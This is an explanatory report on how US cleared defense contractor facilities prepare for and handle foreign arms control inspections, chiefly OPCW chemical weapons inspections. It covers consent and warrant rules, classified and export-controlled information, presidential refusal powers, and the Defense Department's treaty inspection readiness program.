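# Preparing cleared defense contractor facilities to host arms control inspectors

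## Cleared contractor plants and the inspectors who may visit them

A cleared defense contractor is a private company that the US government has approved to handle classified information and that holds a classified contract with the Department of Defense. Some of these companies run plants that arms control treaties open to inspectors from other governments or international organizations. The inspectors hold no American security clearance, and some can arrive at short notice. Preparing for a visit means working out what the inspectors need to see to judge whether the United States is keeping its treaty promises, what they must not see, and how staff will show them the first without revealing the second.

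### How a company comes to hold classified work

Private firms make most American weapons, so much of the country's classified information is kept on private property. Until the early 1990s, each government agency set its own rules for protecting it. According to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), there were about 21 such agencies, and a contractor might need different types of safe for the same item, depending on the customer. In 1993 an executive order replaced these separate schemes with the National Industrial Security Program. The NISPOM, the program's rulebook, binds companies through their contracts.

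A company needs a sponsor to request its clearance, either an agency that wants to give it classified work or a cleared contractor that wants to pass some on. The sponsor writes to one of the five agencies that oversee the program: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The company then fills in a certificate about its foreign interests, which the overseeing agency uses to judge whether a foreign owner or business partner has enough power over the firm to gain access to classified information. For defense work, the company also signs a security agreement accepting the rules and the government's right to inspect. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The top manager and the main security officials need personal clearances.

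If the company meets these requirements, the agency grants a facility clearance, a formal finding that the company is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Despite its name, the clearance is a judgment about the company more than its buildings. The company needs a separate approval of the site's ability to safeguard classified material before keeping any there, and some cleared facilities keep none.

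In practice, most contractors are overseen by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. In fiscal year 2025 it conducted over 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 rule violations.

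At the plant, the work falls to the facility security officer, an employee and US citizen who directs the measures that protect classified information. This officer is used to being inspected. Under the rules now in force, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), DCSA's reviewers may arrive unannounced and examine any area or container that the contractor controls. But those reviewers share the officer's aim of protecting classified information.

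To see classified information, a person must have both a clearance and a need-to-know, which means that whoever holds the information has decided that the person requires it for work on a classified contract or program. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to see a classified project in the next building unless the engineer's work requires it.

A special access program is a classified program with tighter limits on access than its classification level alone would require, and only a senior official with specific authority can create one. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can remove such a program from DCSA's oversight, an arrangement known as a carve-out. A treaty inspector may therefore ask to enter a plant that may contain rooms the government's ordinary security reviewers do not review.

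### Why treaties reach private plants

Private companies run most of the factories that make missiles in the United States. A treaty that limits missiles is easier to trust if each side can inspect some of the places where the other makes or keeps them. Soviet inspectors began working in the United States in 1988 under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and they continuously monitored the gates of a contractor's rocket-motor plant in Utah. Russian inspectors came later under treaties on long-range weapons.

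Chemical inspections involve many more companies, because some ingredients of chemical weapons are also ordinary commercial products. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons but allows peaceful uses of the chemicals, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, have to visit the sites where those uses take place. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives them at plants that the Departments of Defense and Energy neither own nor lease.

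The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* gives the amounts that make a plant subject to inspection. The threshold is a total of 100 grams a year for Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous substances; 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons for Schedule 2, depending on the chemical; and 200 metric tons for Schedule 3, whose chemicals industry makes in bulk. Plants that make more than 200 metric tons a year of certain unlisted organic chemicals are also subject to inspection, because they might be able to make more dangerous chemicals. Schedule 1 affects defense work most directly. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an older legal briefing for industry, reports that the US government and its contractors make and use nearly all of the Schedule 1 chemicals in the country.

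A company whose activity exceeds a threshold must declare it, and the declaration leads to routine inspections. Inspectors compare the company's records with the figures it reported, look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, where the schedule calls for it, check that nobody has diverted material to a forbidden use. An inspection lasts at most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site, unless the American side agrees to extend it. The inspectors record their findings but do not issue a pass or fail result.

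How much of a company's property an inspection covers depends on who runs it. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* describes a plant site as a group of plants under one operator, together with shared services such as the laboratory and the warehouse. Ownership alone does not determine the boundary. The whole site is open to inspection, including plants that had nothing to declare. If a firm makes a declared chemical in one building and does classified work in the next, both could fall inside the boundary. If separate business units run the two buildings, the firm can draw the boundary more narrowly, but it must justify doing so with documents.

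Any country that has joined the convention may ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any facility or location under another member's jurisdiction, as long as the only purpose is to resolve a question about possible non-compliance. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a short guide for companies, says that every American facility is open to such an inspection, whether or not it has declared anything. A satellite workshop or a software laboratory with no chemicals can legally be inspected just as a pesticide plant can. The OPCW keeps staff ready for challenge inspections, and its director-general reported to the member states on that readiness in July 2025, in the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

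The third inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is less relevant to cleared contractors than the other two. It checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The United States, which already has nuclear weapons, accepts these inspections voluntarily and may exclude the agency from places and activities of direct importance to national security.

| Treaty or agreement | Inspectors | American sites | In force in December 2026? |
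|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Soviet, then Russian | Missile bases and storage sites; one rocket-motor plant | No, ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Russian and other post-Soviet | Bases and storage sites for long-range weapons; some missile plants | No, expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Russian | Declared bases and support sites for long-range weapons | No, expired in February 2026 |
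| Treaty on Open Skies, 1992 | Observers from other member states, in aircraft | Any territory, from the air | Yes, but the United States left in 2020 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | OPCW | Declared chemical sites; any site on challenge | Yes, since April 1997 |
| IAEA safeguards agreement and its Additional Protocol | IAEA | Mainly civil nuclear sites | Yes |

The Russian rows no longer apply. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) escorts foreign inspectors at military sites. Its undated page, *On-Site Inspection & Building Capacity Directorate*, lists New START and Open Skies as current missions, but both have since ended for the United States. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November 2026 but made no major breakthrough, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).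 For now, a cleared contractor is most likely to meet foreign inspectors from the OPCW.

### What a site has to protect, and who owns it

A plant usually holds several kinds of "sensitive" information, and different people have the right to release them. Security staff use the term loosely, but before an inspection they have to specify which kind they mean.

Information is classified Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The government controls classified information even when the contractor's own engineers produced it, and a company that loses its clearance must return the material or dispose of it as instructed. Legal title can be less clear. The NISPOM allows for classified papers that contain the contractor's proprietary data, and a company may cite that data as a reason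 to keep the papers after the contract ends. Holding title does not give the company the right to show the papers to anyone.

Export-controlled technology is a wider and less familiar category. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover the drawings, plans and instructions needed to design, build or repair military equipment. Much of this material is unclassified, and it often belongs to the company that produced it. The company still needs government authorization before showing it to a foreigner, even at a plant in the United States.

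Trade secrets, which BIS calls confidential business information, belong to the company. They include recipes, costs, customer lists and machine settings. The government promises to protect them from inspectors as far as the law permits when they are unrelated to the inspection, but the American officials who accompany the inspectors will treat information as confidential only if the plant's staff identify it. BIS does not attach this condition to its promise to protect national security information and ITAR technology.

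One object can fall under all of these headings. The internal shape of a rocket motor might be classified, the drawings for its casing export-controlled, and the method of mixing its propellant a trade secret. The mixing method is the firm's own property, so a manager might sensibly give it away to settle an inspector's doubts. But the manager has no authority to expose the classified shape, and doing so may be a crime.

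### Where the security rules and the treaties collide

Under the NISPOM, a person may receive classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. An OPCW inspector meets none of these conditions. Foreigners can sometimes get a limited authorization, but only if they have rare skills that a particular classified contract urgently needs. This authorization excludes Top Secret information and anything the government is unwilling to release to that person's country. Otherwise, a contractor may disclose classified information to a foreign person only if the contract provides for it and the responsible agency has agreed in writing.

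The rules allow foreign visitors on classified business. The visitor's government, normally through its embassy, sends a request to the U.S. government, which can approve it, deny it or decline to rule on it. Even if the request is approved, the contractor may turn the visitor away. For treaty inspections, the United States consented in principle when it joined the treaty, before any visit was requested, and it must give the other members access even if the visit does not suit the company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* records that consent for routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

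Inspectors can gain access to classified information without being handed any documents. The NISPOM defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, so a visitor who can study an uncovered classified assembly through an open door has had access to it. A plant also cannot rely on tighter physical security alone, because inspectors may ask about the security measures themselves. BIS lists armed guards, motion detectors and enclosed control rooms among the possible signs of Schedule 1 activity that companies should be ready to discuss. It accepts that plants have legitimate reasons for these features, but a cleared facility will tend to have more of them to explain than an ordinary chemical works.

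The treaty gives inspectors access to places and to enough evidence to settle a question about chemicals or missiles, while the security rules forbid the release of particular information. The two duties conflict only where seeing the place would reveal that information, and staff can often prevent this by covering a machine, logging off the computers or planning a route that avoids a room. The Defense Department runs a readiness program, DTIRP, to help contractors find such measures before inspectors arrive.

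The treaty binds the United States, so the company cannot treat the inspection as a private matter between itself and the inspectors. If the owner of a chemical plant refuses entry for a routine inspection, BIS will seek a warrant.

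## Who can admit or refuse inspectors at a private plant

Consent, a warrant, a contractual duty or a government refusal can settle whether foreign inspectors enter a private plant. The simplest is consent, the company's own permission. A warrant is a judge's order that admits the inspectors without that permission. A contractual duty is a promise to admit someone to the site in return for government business. In a government refusal, the United States turns the inspectors away whatever the company wants. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998), which turned the treaty's promises into domestic law, sets the rules on all four for inspections under that convention.

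The Act makes the State Department the "United States National Authority", the office that deals with the OPCW. No inspection under the Convention may take place in the United States without the department's authorization, so an OPCW team that arrived with only its own papers would have no right to enter.

### The request for consent

When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department must send written notice to the plant's owner and operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason the OPCW picked the site, the dates and the inspectors' names. BIS sends a second notice to the plant's contact person, asking whether the company consents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS will seek a warrant if the company does not consent within four hours. For a Schedule 1 plant, the OPCW has to give only 24 hours' notice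 before its team arrives in the country, so four hours is a large part of the warning. A Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours' notice before the team reaches the site.

Under the Act, the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of a plant may withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The United States and the OPCW often negotiate a facility agreement, which fixes the inspection procedures for one site, but it cannot limit the right to refuse. The Act does not rank the people who may give or withhold consent. A cleared site can have a landlord, a parent company and a plant manager, and whoever consents vouches for having the authority to do so.

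Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that consents to an inspection agrees to let the inspectors and their American escorts enter any area, examine any item, interview staff and read any records that the inspectors need for their task. The inspectors must keep to the purpose of the inspection and work in the least intrusive way that will achieve it. If they ask to see a particular building, the Host Team Leader, who heads the American side, decides whether the request is reasonable, rather than the company. Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the Convention requires it.

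### Two kinds of warrant

If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection. It can get one without suspecting the company of anything. The U.S. Congress told judges to issue the warrant promptly once the government swears to a list of facts:

- The Convention is in force for the United States, and the plant has to report its chemicals and is open to routine inspection.
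- The purpose fits the type of plant. At a Schedule 3 plant, it is to check that activities match the declaration.
- The OPCW chose the site by the proper procedure, which for Schedule 3 plants is a weighted random draw.
- The visit stays within the quotas. A Schedule 2 or 3 site must have had no more than one routine inspection already that calendar year, and a Schedule 3 visit must not take the national total above 20.
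- The affidavit names the areas and documents to be searched, gives the earliest start and latest finish, and keeps to the Convention's time limits.

Nothing on the list concerns wrongdoing, so even a company with a spotless record has little to contest. The company will probably not be heard anyway, because the judge hears only the government's side unless the government requests otherwise. The company can sue afterwards to challenge the Act's constitutionality.

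The consent stage is much the same for a challenge inspection. According to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the company again has four hours to answer, and if it does not agree, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal search warrant. The standard for that warrant is much higher. The government needs probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, backed by sworn evidence, to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the Act. It must describe in detail the place and things to be searched, and give the judge the evidence or reasons that the accusing country supplied, along with anything else that points to a violation.

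Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can request a challenge inspection to resolve a question about possible non-compliance, but an American judge needs more than a question to issue a warrant. Suppose a foreign government accuses a missile contractor of hiding nerve agent, offers a satellite photograph and an anonymous tip as evidence, and the contractor refuses entry. The OPCW might well send a team, but the judge might well decline to issue the warrant. The United States would then be obliged to provide access that its own courts would not allow. The Convention eases this problem by letting a member take account of its constitutional limits on searches, but the member must still try to resolve the doubt by other means.

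A warrant may have some appeal for a cleared plant, because a warrant for a challenge inspection must specify the areas, documents, equipment, computers and samples in advance, while consent covers whatever the inspectors turn out to need. But the government drafts the application, and the company may have no chance to explain which rooms matter most. Consenting does not get the company a narrower inspection either. Under the regulation on routine inspections, a consenting company must give the same access that is available under the Act's warrant provisions.

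### Penalties and compensation

A manager may lawfully refuse consent when BIS telephones to request it, but may not refuse entry once the government has a warrant, because the Act makes it an offense to willfully refuse entry to an inspection it authorizes, or to disrupt, delay or impede one. A manager who consents and then blocks access partway through the inspection is in a weaker position than one who refused at the start, since the Act has no procedure for withdrawing consent.

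The maximum civil penalty is $48,119 per violation from January 2025, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024). eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings* counts each day as a new violation and lists the older maximum of $25,000, which the Commerce Department has since raised for inflation. For failing to keep or hand over records, the adjusted maximum is $9,624. A person who knowingly commits either offense can also face a criminal fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

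A company accused of a civil violation can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who must consider the company's ability to pay, its past record and whether it had an internal compliance program. The U.S. Congress also allowed the government to deduct the penalty from any money it owes the company, so a defense contractor awaiting payment on a large contract might be unable to withhold the fine.

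The Act also lets a company sue the United States for compensation if an inspector takes or reveals its proprietary information without authorization. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, the doctrine that normally shields it from lawsuits. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department pursues diplomatic remedies. In court, the company must make an initial case that the inspection caused the loss, which the government must then disprove. If the United States has to pay, the Act imposes sanctions for at least ten years on the foreign inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped to leak the information. These remedies concern business secrets and do not help recover a classified design that an inspector has seen.

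### What a contract may demand

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, and the warrant rules put that protection into practice. A government agency could easily get around those rules by adding a clause to every defense contract in which the company agrees in advance to admit OPCW inspectors. A firm that depends on defense work would find it hard to refuse the clause.

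Congress has twice restricted the government's use of contracts to obtain waivers of constitutional rights. Section 102 of the Act, now 22 USC 6712, bars the government from requiring any person to waive a constitutional right for a purpose related to the Convention as a condition of a contract or of "receiving any benefit from the United States". The U.S. Code's *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors* (2011), 41 USC 2309, forbids requiring such a waiver from a contractor as a condition of a federal contract. It is among the laws on government purchasing, where contracting officers are more likely to see it.

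The purchasing law bars an agency from making a contractor promise to waive the warrant requirement for OPCW inspections. The agency may still require the contractor to permit inspections that check whether it is meeting the contract's terms. An Army office that buys rocket propellant, for example, can insist on visiting the plant to test the propellant, count the stock and examine the storage.

Other clauses fall between these two. An agency might require a contractor to report any OPCW notice within an hour, or to prepare a plan for protecting classified rooms during a visit. The bans don't seem to rule out either requirement, because the contractor gives up no constitutional right by complying. Both bans apply only to the Chemical Weapons Convention and its Act. They do not affect DCSA's security reviews, which have nothing to do with the Convention, and they would not stop an agency from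 asking for advance consent to inspections under a different treaty.

### When the government refuses

The President can keep out a particular inspector, because the Convention lets each member object to individuals the OPCW proposes to use. The U.S. Congress requires the President to give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the person has belonged to a group involved in terrorism, has committed an act that would be a felony under American law, or would endanger the country's security or its "economic well-being" by joining the team. No court can review the objection.

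A company has no such veto. It sees the inspectors' names in the notice and can raise a concern with BIS, but by then it is late, because the Convention expects member states to object before the OPCW announces an inspection. The rule is better suited to keeping a suspected intelligence officer off the approved list than to helping a plant that recognizes an inspector as a competitor's former chemist.

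Section 307 of the Act, "National security exception", goes much further. It provides that the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after finding that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United ...". The section opens with the qualification "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but does not specify what would make a denial consistent with that objective.

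The President's power under Section 307 is very broad on paper, since it covers both private plants and government sites and requires only a possible threat to national security. But the Convention contains no matching right to refuse an inspection on those grounds, and an act of Congress cannot remove a duty that the United States owes to other countries. A President who used Section 307 to block a properly requested challenge inspection would probably be breaking the treaty, even though the refusal would be lawful under American law. Other countries might also copy the example, which would make it harder for the United States to get its own suspicions checked.

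Only the President can decide whether to admit or refuse inspectors. A contractor that thinks an inspection would expose a secret weapons program can warn the agency that owns the program, but it cannot itself invoke the exception to keep inspectors out.

### Commerce or Defense in the lead

Who heads the American side at the plant depends on who owns and operates the site. An executive order authorizes the Department of Commerce (1999) to issue regulations under the Act and to obtain and carry out warrants. Its rules apply to everyone in the United States except certain government facilities. BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* lists these as the facilities of the Departments of Defense and Energy, and those of any other agency that asks to be left out.

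The Act requires an FBI agent to accompany every OPCW team, whichever department leads. It bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from joining the team, so a company that admits treaty inspectors does not also admit its waste and workplace safety regulators.

Some government-owned plants are run by contractors, such as an Army ammunition factory operated by a private firm. BIS counts these as government facilities, because the definition includes sites that contractors operate on an agency's behalf. The Commerce rules therefore do not apply, and the Defense Department takes the lead. In April 2021, for example, DTRA staff accompanied an OPCW team that checked the chemical weapons stored at the Blue Grass Chemical Activity in Kentucky, as the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success* reported.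 Consent is also less of an obstacle at these plants, because the Act accepts it from the owner, which is the government.

If a government agency leases a building it owns to a company that can decide independently how to use it, the building counts as private and Commerce leads.

A plant that the contractor owns and runs for itself is also private, not a "Department of Defense facility", even if the Defense Department buys everything the plant makes and has classified every drawing in it. The Host Team Leader comes from Commerce. The company decides whether to consent to the inspection, and if it refuses, the government needs a warrant. The Defense Department still has secrets to protect there, and the State Department can arrange for officials from other agencies to join the host team, although the Act requires it to keep their number to a minimum.

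The hardest case is a company-owned site with both classified and commercial work. Suppose a firm makes a declared Schedule 2 chemical in one building and guidance systems for a classified missile in another. The inspectors may ask to see the second building to clear up an ambiguity. The Commerce official has to consult the company and then judge whether the request is reasonable, even though the secrets inside belong to the Defense Department. If the building houses a special access program, that official may lack the clearance or need-to-know to learn what is inside. The Defense Department therefore has to give Commerce any warning early and may have to leave out the reason.

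A site could be even more complicated if the Defense Department leased and operated one building inside the company's fence. The definitions would make that building a government facility and leave the rest private, but they do not establish which department would lead an inspection of the whole site.

### Nuclear secrets and export controls

A company cannot consent to the release of information that belongs to the government. This prohibition is strictest for Restricted Data, a category Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is Restricted Data from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has marked it.

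By law, sharing Restricted Data with foreigners requires a formal agreement. DoD (2011) applies the same rule to Defense Department staff, who may not disclose American atomic information to foreign governments or regional defense organizations unless it meets the criteria in an applicable agreement. The OPCW is neither a government nor a defense organization, so neither a plant manager nor a Host Team Leader can show its inspectors a warhead drawing to resolve a doubt, even if the drawing seems harmless. The site has to resolve the doubt another way. Much Restricted Data is at Energy Department sites outside the Commerce rules, but a private contractor that makes parts for nuclear missiles may also have some.

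Export controls also apply to what inspectors see inside the plant, but they are more flexible. For commercial technology with possible military uses, the Commerce Department's *Export Administration Regulations* include a license exception for international inspections under the Convention. A license exception lets an exporter proceed without applying for a license if the export meets the exception's conditions.

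The Code of Federal Regulations forbids anyone to divulge ITAR-controlled military technology to the inspectors without authorization from the U.S. government, and a company's consent to an inspection does not cover this technology. The plant must identify any such technology it knows about to BIS's host team. BIS's promise to protect ITAR information is therefore of limited use to a company that has not worked out which of its technology is controlled. This is especially difficult at a Schedule 1 plant, because technical data about Schedule 1 chemicals is itself ITAR-controlled. The host team needs authorization before it can show inspectors some of the information about how the plant makes the chemicals they have come to check.

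The regulation's definition of consent does not include the same explicit exception for classified information. The NISPOM's limits on disclosure still apply, so this omission does not permit a company to disclose such information.

### The exclusion in the nuclear agreement

The United States kept a much stronger right to refuse in its agreements with the IAEA. Under the national security exclusion, it can keep inspectors away from a place or activity altogether. In its instruction to staff, DoD (2019) calls this a "unilateral right" belonging to any agency that is responsible for carrying out the agreements and has national security interests to protect. The responsible agencies include the Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and State, the CIA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The President does not have to make the decision personally, and the IAEA does not have to agree to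 it.

The United States mostly applies the exclusion before any inspector travels. It gives the IAEA a list of nuclear facilities that the agency may choose to inspect and a declaration of other nuclear-related activities. Defense officials have 60 days to review each proposed list or declaration and remove anything of "direct national security significance". If they do not have enough information to decide, they leave the item out until they do. If circumstances change, they can also withdraw a facility that the IAEA is already inspecting, for a fixed period or indefinitely. The IAEA may never learn that an excluded activity exists, whereas an OPCW team that is refused access to an area at least knows the area is there.

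Under the protocol that covers the wider declaration, the exclusion applies to military programs that the Defense Department funds, as well as to places it owns or leases. The exclusion can therefore keep the IAEA out of a contractor's own laboratory if the department funds a military program there. Under the chemical rules, the same funding would not even change who leads an OPCW inspection. The contractor cannot claim the exclusion itself. It tells the Defense Department's program manager that it has an activity to report, and the manager either works out how to give the IAEA access safely or requests the exclusion in writing.

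DoD tells its staff that during a visit they should first use managed access, which limits what inspectors see without turning them away, and resort to the exclusion only if managed access would fail to protect the secret. But if the agencies disagree and the treaty's deadlines leave no time to settle the matter, Defense officials must apply the exclusion by default.

This arrangement does relatively little to weaken the nuclear agreement, because the IAEA is not trying to establish that the United States has no nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, however, bans a whole class of weapon for every member. If each member could exclude any site it called sensitive, a member that wanted to cheat would hide its nerve agent at one of those sites.

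## The Defense Department's treaty inspection readiness program

A plant is ready for inspectors if its staff can give them the access the treaty requires, in the time it allows, while protecting the plant's secrets. Readiness is separate from treaty compliance. A chemical plant might make exactly what it declared and still be unready because its production records are in three offices and the only route to the reactor passes an uncovered missile part. A plant that hides nerve agent might still host inspectors smoothly. Ordinary security doesn't make a plant ready either, because it is designed to keep out uncleared foreigners, and the plant must admit a group of them for an inspection.

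The Defense Department helps sites prepare through the DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program, or DTIRP. Instruction 5205.10, *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), sets the program's rules and describes it as a "security preparedness and outreach program" for sites subject to inspection on the ground or from the air. DTIRP staff advise on security. They do not rule on whether a site complies with a treaty, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition gives them guidance on compliance. They must work through the department's existing security and counterintelligence programs, so a contractor should not end up with a separate security system for inspectors.

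### From missile plants to arms control in general

The Defense Department started the Defense Contractor Inspection Readiness Program in August 1990, almost a year before the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I. The program served private plants that the treaty would open to Soviet inspectors. In 1991 the department expanded the program beyond contractors and beyond START, and renamed it the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program.

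The department assigned the program to the On-Site Inspection Agency, which it had created in 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty. *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (Baybutt, 1996), the program's first directive, replaced a four-year-old memorandum. Under the directive, the agency's director managed the program and chaired a new Coordination Group of the defense organizations involved. The Defense Special Weapons Agency advised on nuclear matters and verification technology.

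In 1998 the department merged both agencies into DTRA, and a new directive later put DTRA in charge of the program (Department of Defense, 2000). The directive also narrowed the help offered to industry. In 1996 the task had been to advise defense plants that were "vulnerable during arms control activities". From 2000 it was to advise, only on request, contractor facilities responsible for protecting DoD "equities", meaning the programs, equipment and information in which the department has a stake.

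The 2009 instruction kept that wording. By then the department had downgraded the directive to an instruction, which a less senior official can sign, and had changed the DTRA director's title from Executive Agent to Lead Agent, but the duties stayed nearly the same.

### What DTRA has to do

DTRA gives inspection advice and support "on an as-requested basis", and the head of the military service or defense agency concerned has to approve the request, so a contractor that wants help will normally go through its customer. The instruction binds only the Defense Department's own organizations. Contractors don't have to ask for help, and one could make no preparations until BIS calls about an inspection.

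If a request gets through, DTRA can send an assistance team. The agency recruits, trains and equips these teams and can borrow specialists from other agencies.

DTRA must also analyze the threats specific to arms control and identify which American secrets are exposed to them. The threat is whatever an inspector could learn on a lawful visit by looking around, asking questions, reading records or taking samples. Its seriousness depends on the plant. An inspector trained as a rocket engineer can learn little from a warehouse full of drums, but might estimate a missile's performance from a motor casing left on the shop floor. The Air Force does a similar analysis for IAEA visits, which the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026) calls a security vulnerability assessment. It covers contracted work as well as the Air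 Force's own.

Counterintelligence support addresses the possibility that an inspector is also collecting information for a spy agency. DTRA supplies counterintelligence specialists for the assistance teams, along with technical training and analysis, and coordinates this work with the services.

Contractors can use the program's outreach without hosting a visit. DTRA produces educational materials in coordination with the office that manages the relevant treaty, and it helps the department's security academy develop courses for industry and government. It can also advise foreigners who ask about arms control security, but it must check with the department's policy staff that these contacts do not compromise American negotiating positions. A briefing on how to protect a missile plant, for example, could easily reveal how much access the United States was prepared to concede.

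DTRA depends on other organizations for much of the expertise, and all of those below can lend people to its assistance teams.

| Organization | Contribution to DTIRP |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Protection of information systems, and operations security, which means concealing the everyday clues that give away secret activity |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Intelligence from all sources, including analysis of technology transfer, published literature and imagery |
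| Defense Security Service (now DCSA) | Direct help to contractors, information on countermeasures, and training |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Research and analysis on communications |
| Military services and other defense agencies | Approval of requests, and security guidance to their own commands |

By 1999 the program's members also included the Energy and Commerce Departments, the CIA and the FBI. Contractors cannot be members of the Coordination Group because the instruction restricts membership to federal officers and employees.

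### When a plant has several defense customers

The Defense Department calls its constituent organizations, such as the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency, components. Under Instruction 5205.10, the component that "either administers or is obligated to fund a contract" at an industrial plant is responsible for any DTIRP action that affects the plant. This makes sense because the customer knows which parts of the work are secret and has the authority to decide how to protect them.

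One department can be responsible for preparing a plant while another leads the inspection. The Commerce Department leads inspections at company-owned chemical plants, but if a plant's only defense contract is with the Navy, the Navy is responsible for the DTIRP work there.

The rule is harder to apply when a company has several contracts. Suppose it builds a guidance unit for the Navy and a sensor for the Air Force, and a defense agency administers both contracts. All three components fit the definition, and the instruction does not put any of them in the lead. It requires only that anyone who contacts the plant about DTIRP first coordinate with every component that funds or administers a contract there. DTRA must do this before calling the facility security officer to arrange a visit.

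The coordination keeps one customer's inspection plans from exposing another customer's equipment. Without it, the Navy might approve an inspection route that hid its guidance unit but led the inspectors past the Air Force's sensor. But the instruction sets no deadline for the components to reply and no procedure for settling disagreements. These gaps are tolerable when a plant is preparing months ahead, but much less so when the OPCW has given 24 hours' notice.

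Special access programs also make it harder to identify every customer to coordinate with, because the existence of a contract may itself be secret. The instruction requires the under secretary for policy to guide and oversee the offices that run these programs, so that DTIRP's help meets their needs. It does not specify how DTRA would learn that a plant had such a program. The company is probably the best place to start, though even its security officer may not have access to everything on the site.

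Under a separate provision, the head of any component involved in any way in carrying out arms control agreements must ensure that the component's facilities, activities and programs, "wherever located", have cost-effective security plans that take those agreements into account. "Wherever located" seems to cover a Navy program inside a contractor's plant. The Defense Department has therefore placed the duty on the component, as the customer, although the company's staff will have to do much of the writing of a readiness plan.

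### What a contractor receives and who pays

A January 2003 DTRA fact sheet on the Chemical Weapons Convention lists three services for American facilities: assistance visits, practical exercises and information materials. During assistance visits, specialists come to the plant to advise on its particular problems. The exercises let staff practice before real inspectors come. The instruction adds counterintelligence support and training. None of these services includes money for covers, extra escorts or a two-day production line stoppage.

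DTRA has its own budget for DTIRP, and the instruction does not require defense contractors to pay for the advice, so it appears to be free to them. The contract will determine whether a company can charge its customer for the cost of following the advice.

Companies outside defense work face more conditions. In 1996 the On-Site Inspection Agency could advise them if they asked and the under secretary for acquisition approved. The 2000 directive also required DTRA to coordinate with a second office and obtain authorization, and it made the help "subject to reimbursement, as appropriate". The 2009 instruction repeats these terms without giving prices or explaining when payment would be appropriate. A pesticide maker with no defense contract might therefore get a visit and might be charged for it, and BIS is the more obvious place for it to seek advice.

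Many chemical companies with defense contracts fall between these two cases. If such a firm has a classified workshop beside a commercial reactor, DTIRP focuses on the workshop. A good assistance team would presumably notice if the reactor's control screens revealed a valuable recipe, but the department does not pay the team to protect the recipe.

The government's spending on this work is difficult to determine. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2002 Amended Budget Submission* (2001) requested $259.8 million for the whole agency, but its summary tables do not show DTIRP separately. DTRA named three primary objectives for its arms control work that year: inspecting foreign sites, escorting inspectors at American ones, and acquiring the technology needed to carry out treaties. It did not list preparing contractors as a primary objective. The directives and the instruction establish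 what DTRA must offer, but they do not record how many plants have asked for a visit.

### Adviser and escort

DTRA also escorts the inspectors. It processes an OPCW team at the point of entry, arranges its transport and accompanies it at the site, in support of Commerce if the site is commercial. DTRA may therefore escort inspectors through a plant that it previously advised on what to cover.

DTRA works for the United States both when it helps American plants prepare for inspections and when it escorts inspectors or inspects foreign sites. The OPCW's inspectors judge the American plants, so DTRA does not have the conflict of interest of an accounting firm that audits a company it advises. People who escort inspectors or inspect foreign sites know what inspectors tend to ask and where they tend to look, which helps them advise plants. Most of that experience came from military sites, at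 least in the early years. By January 2003, the OPCW had made 340 visits and inspections at the Defense Department's chemical weapons sites, compared with 28 inspections in the chemical industry.

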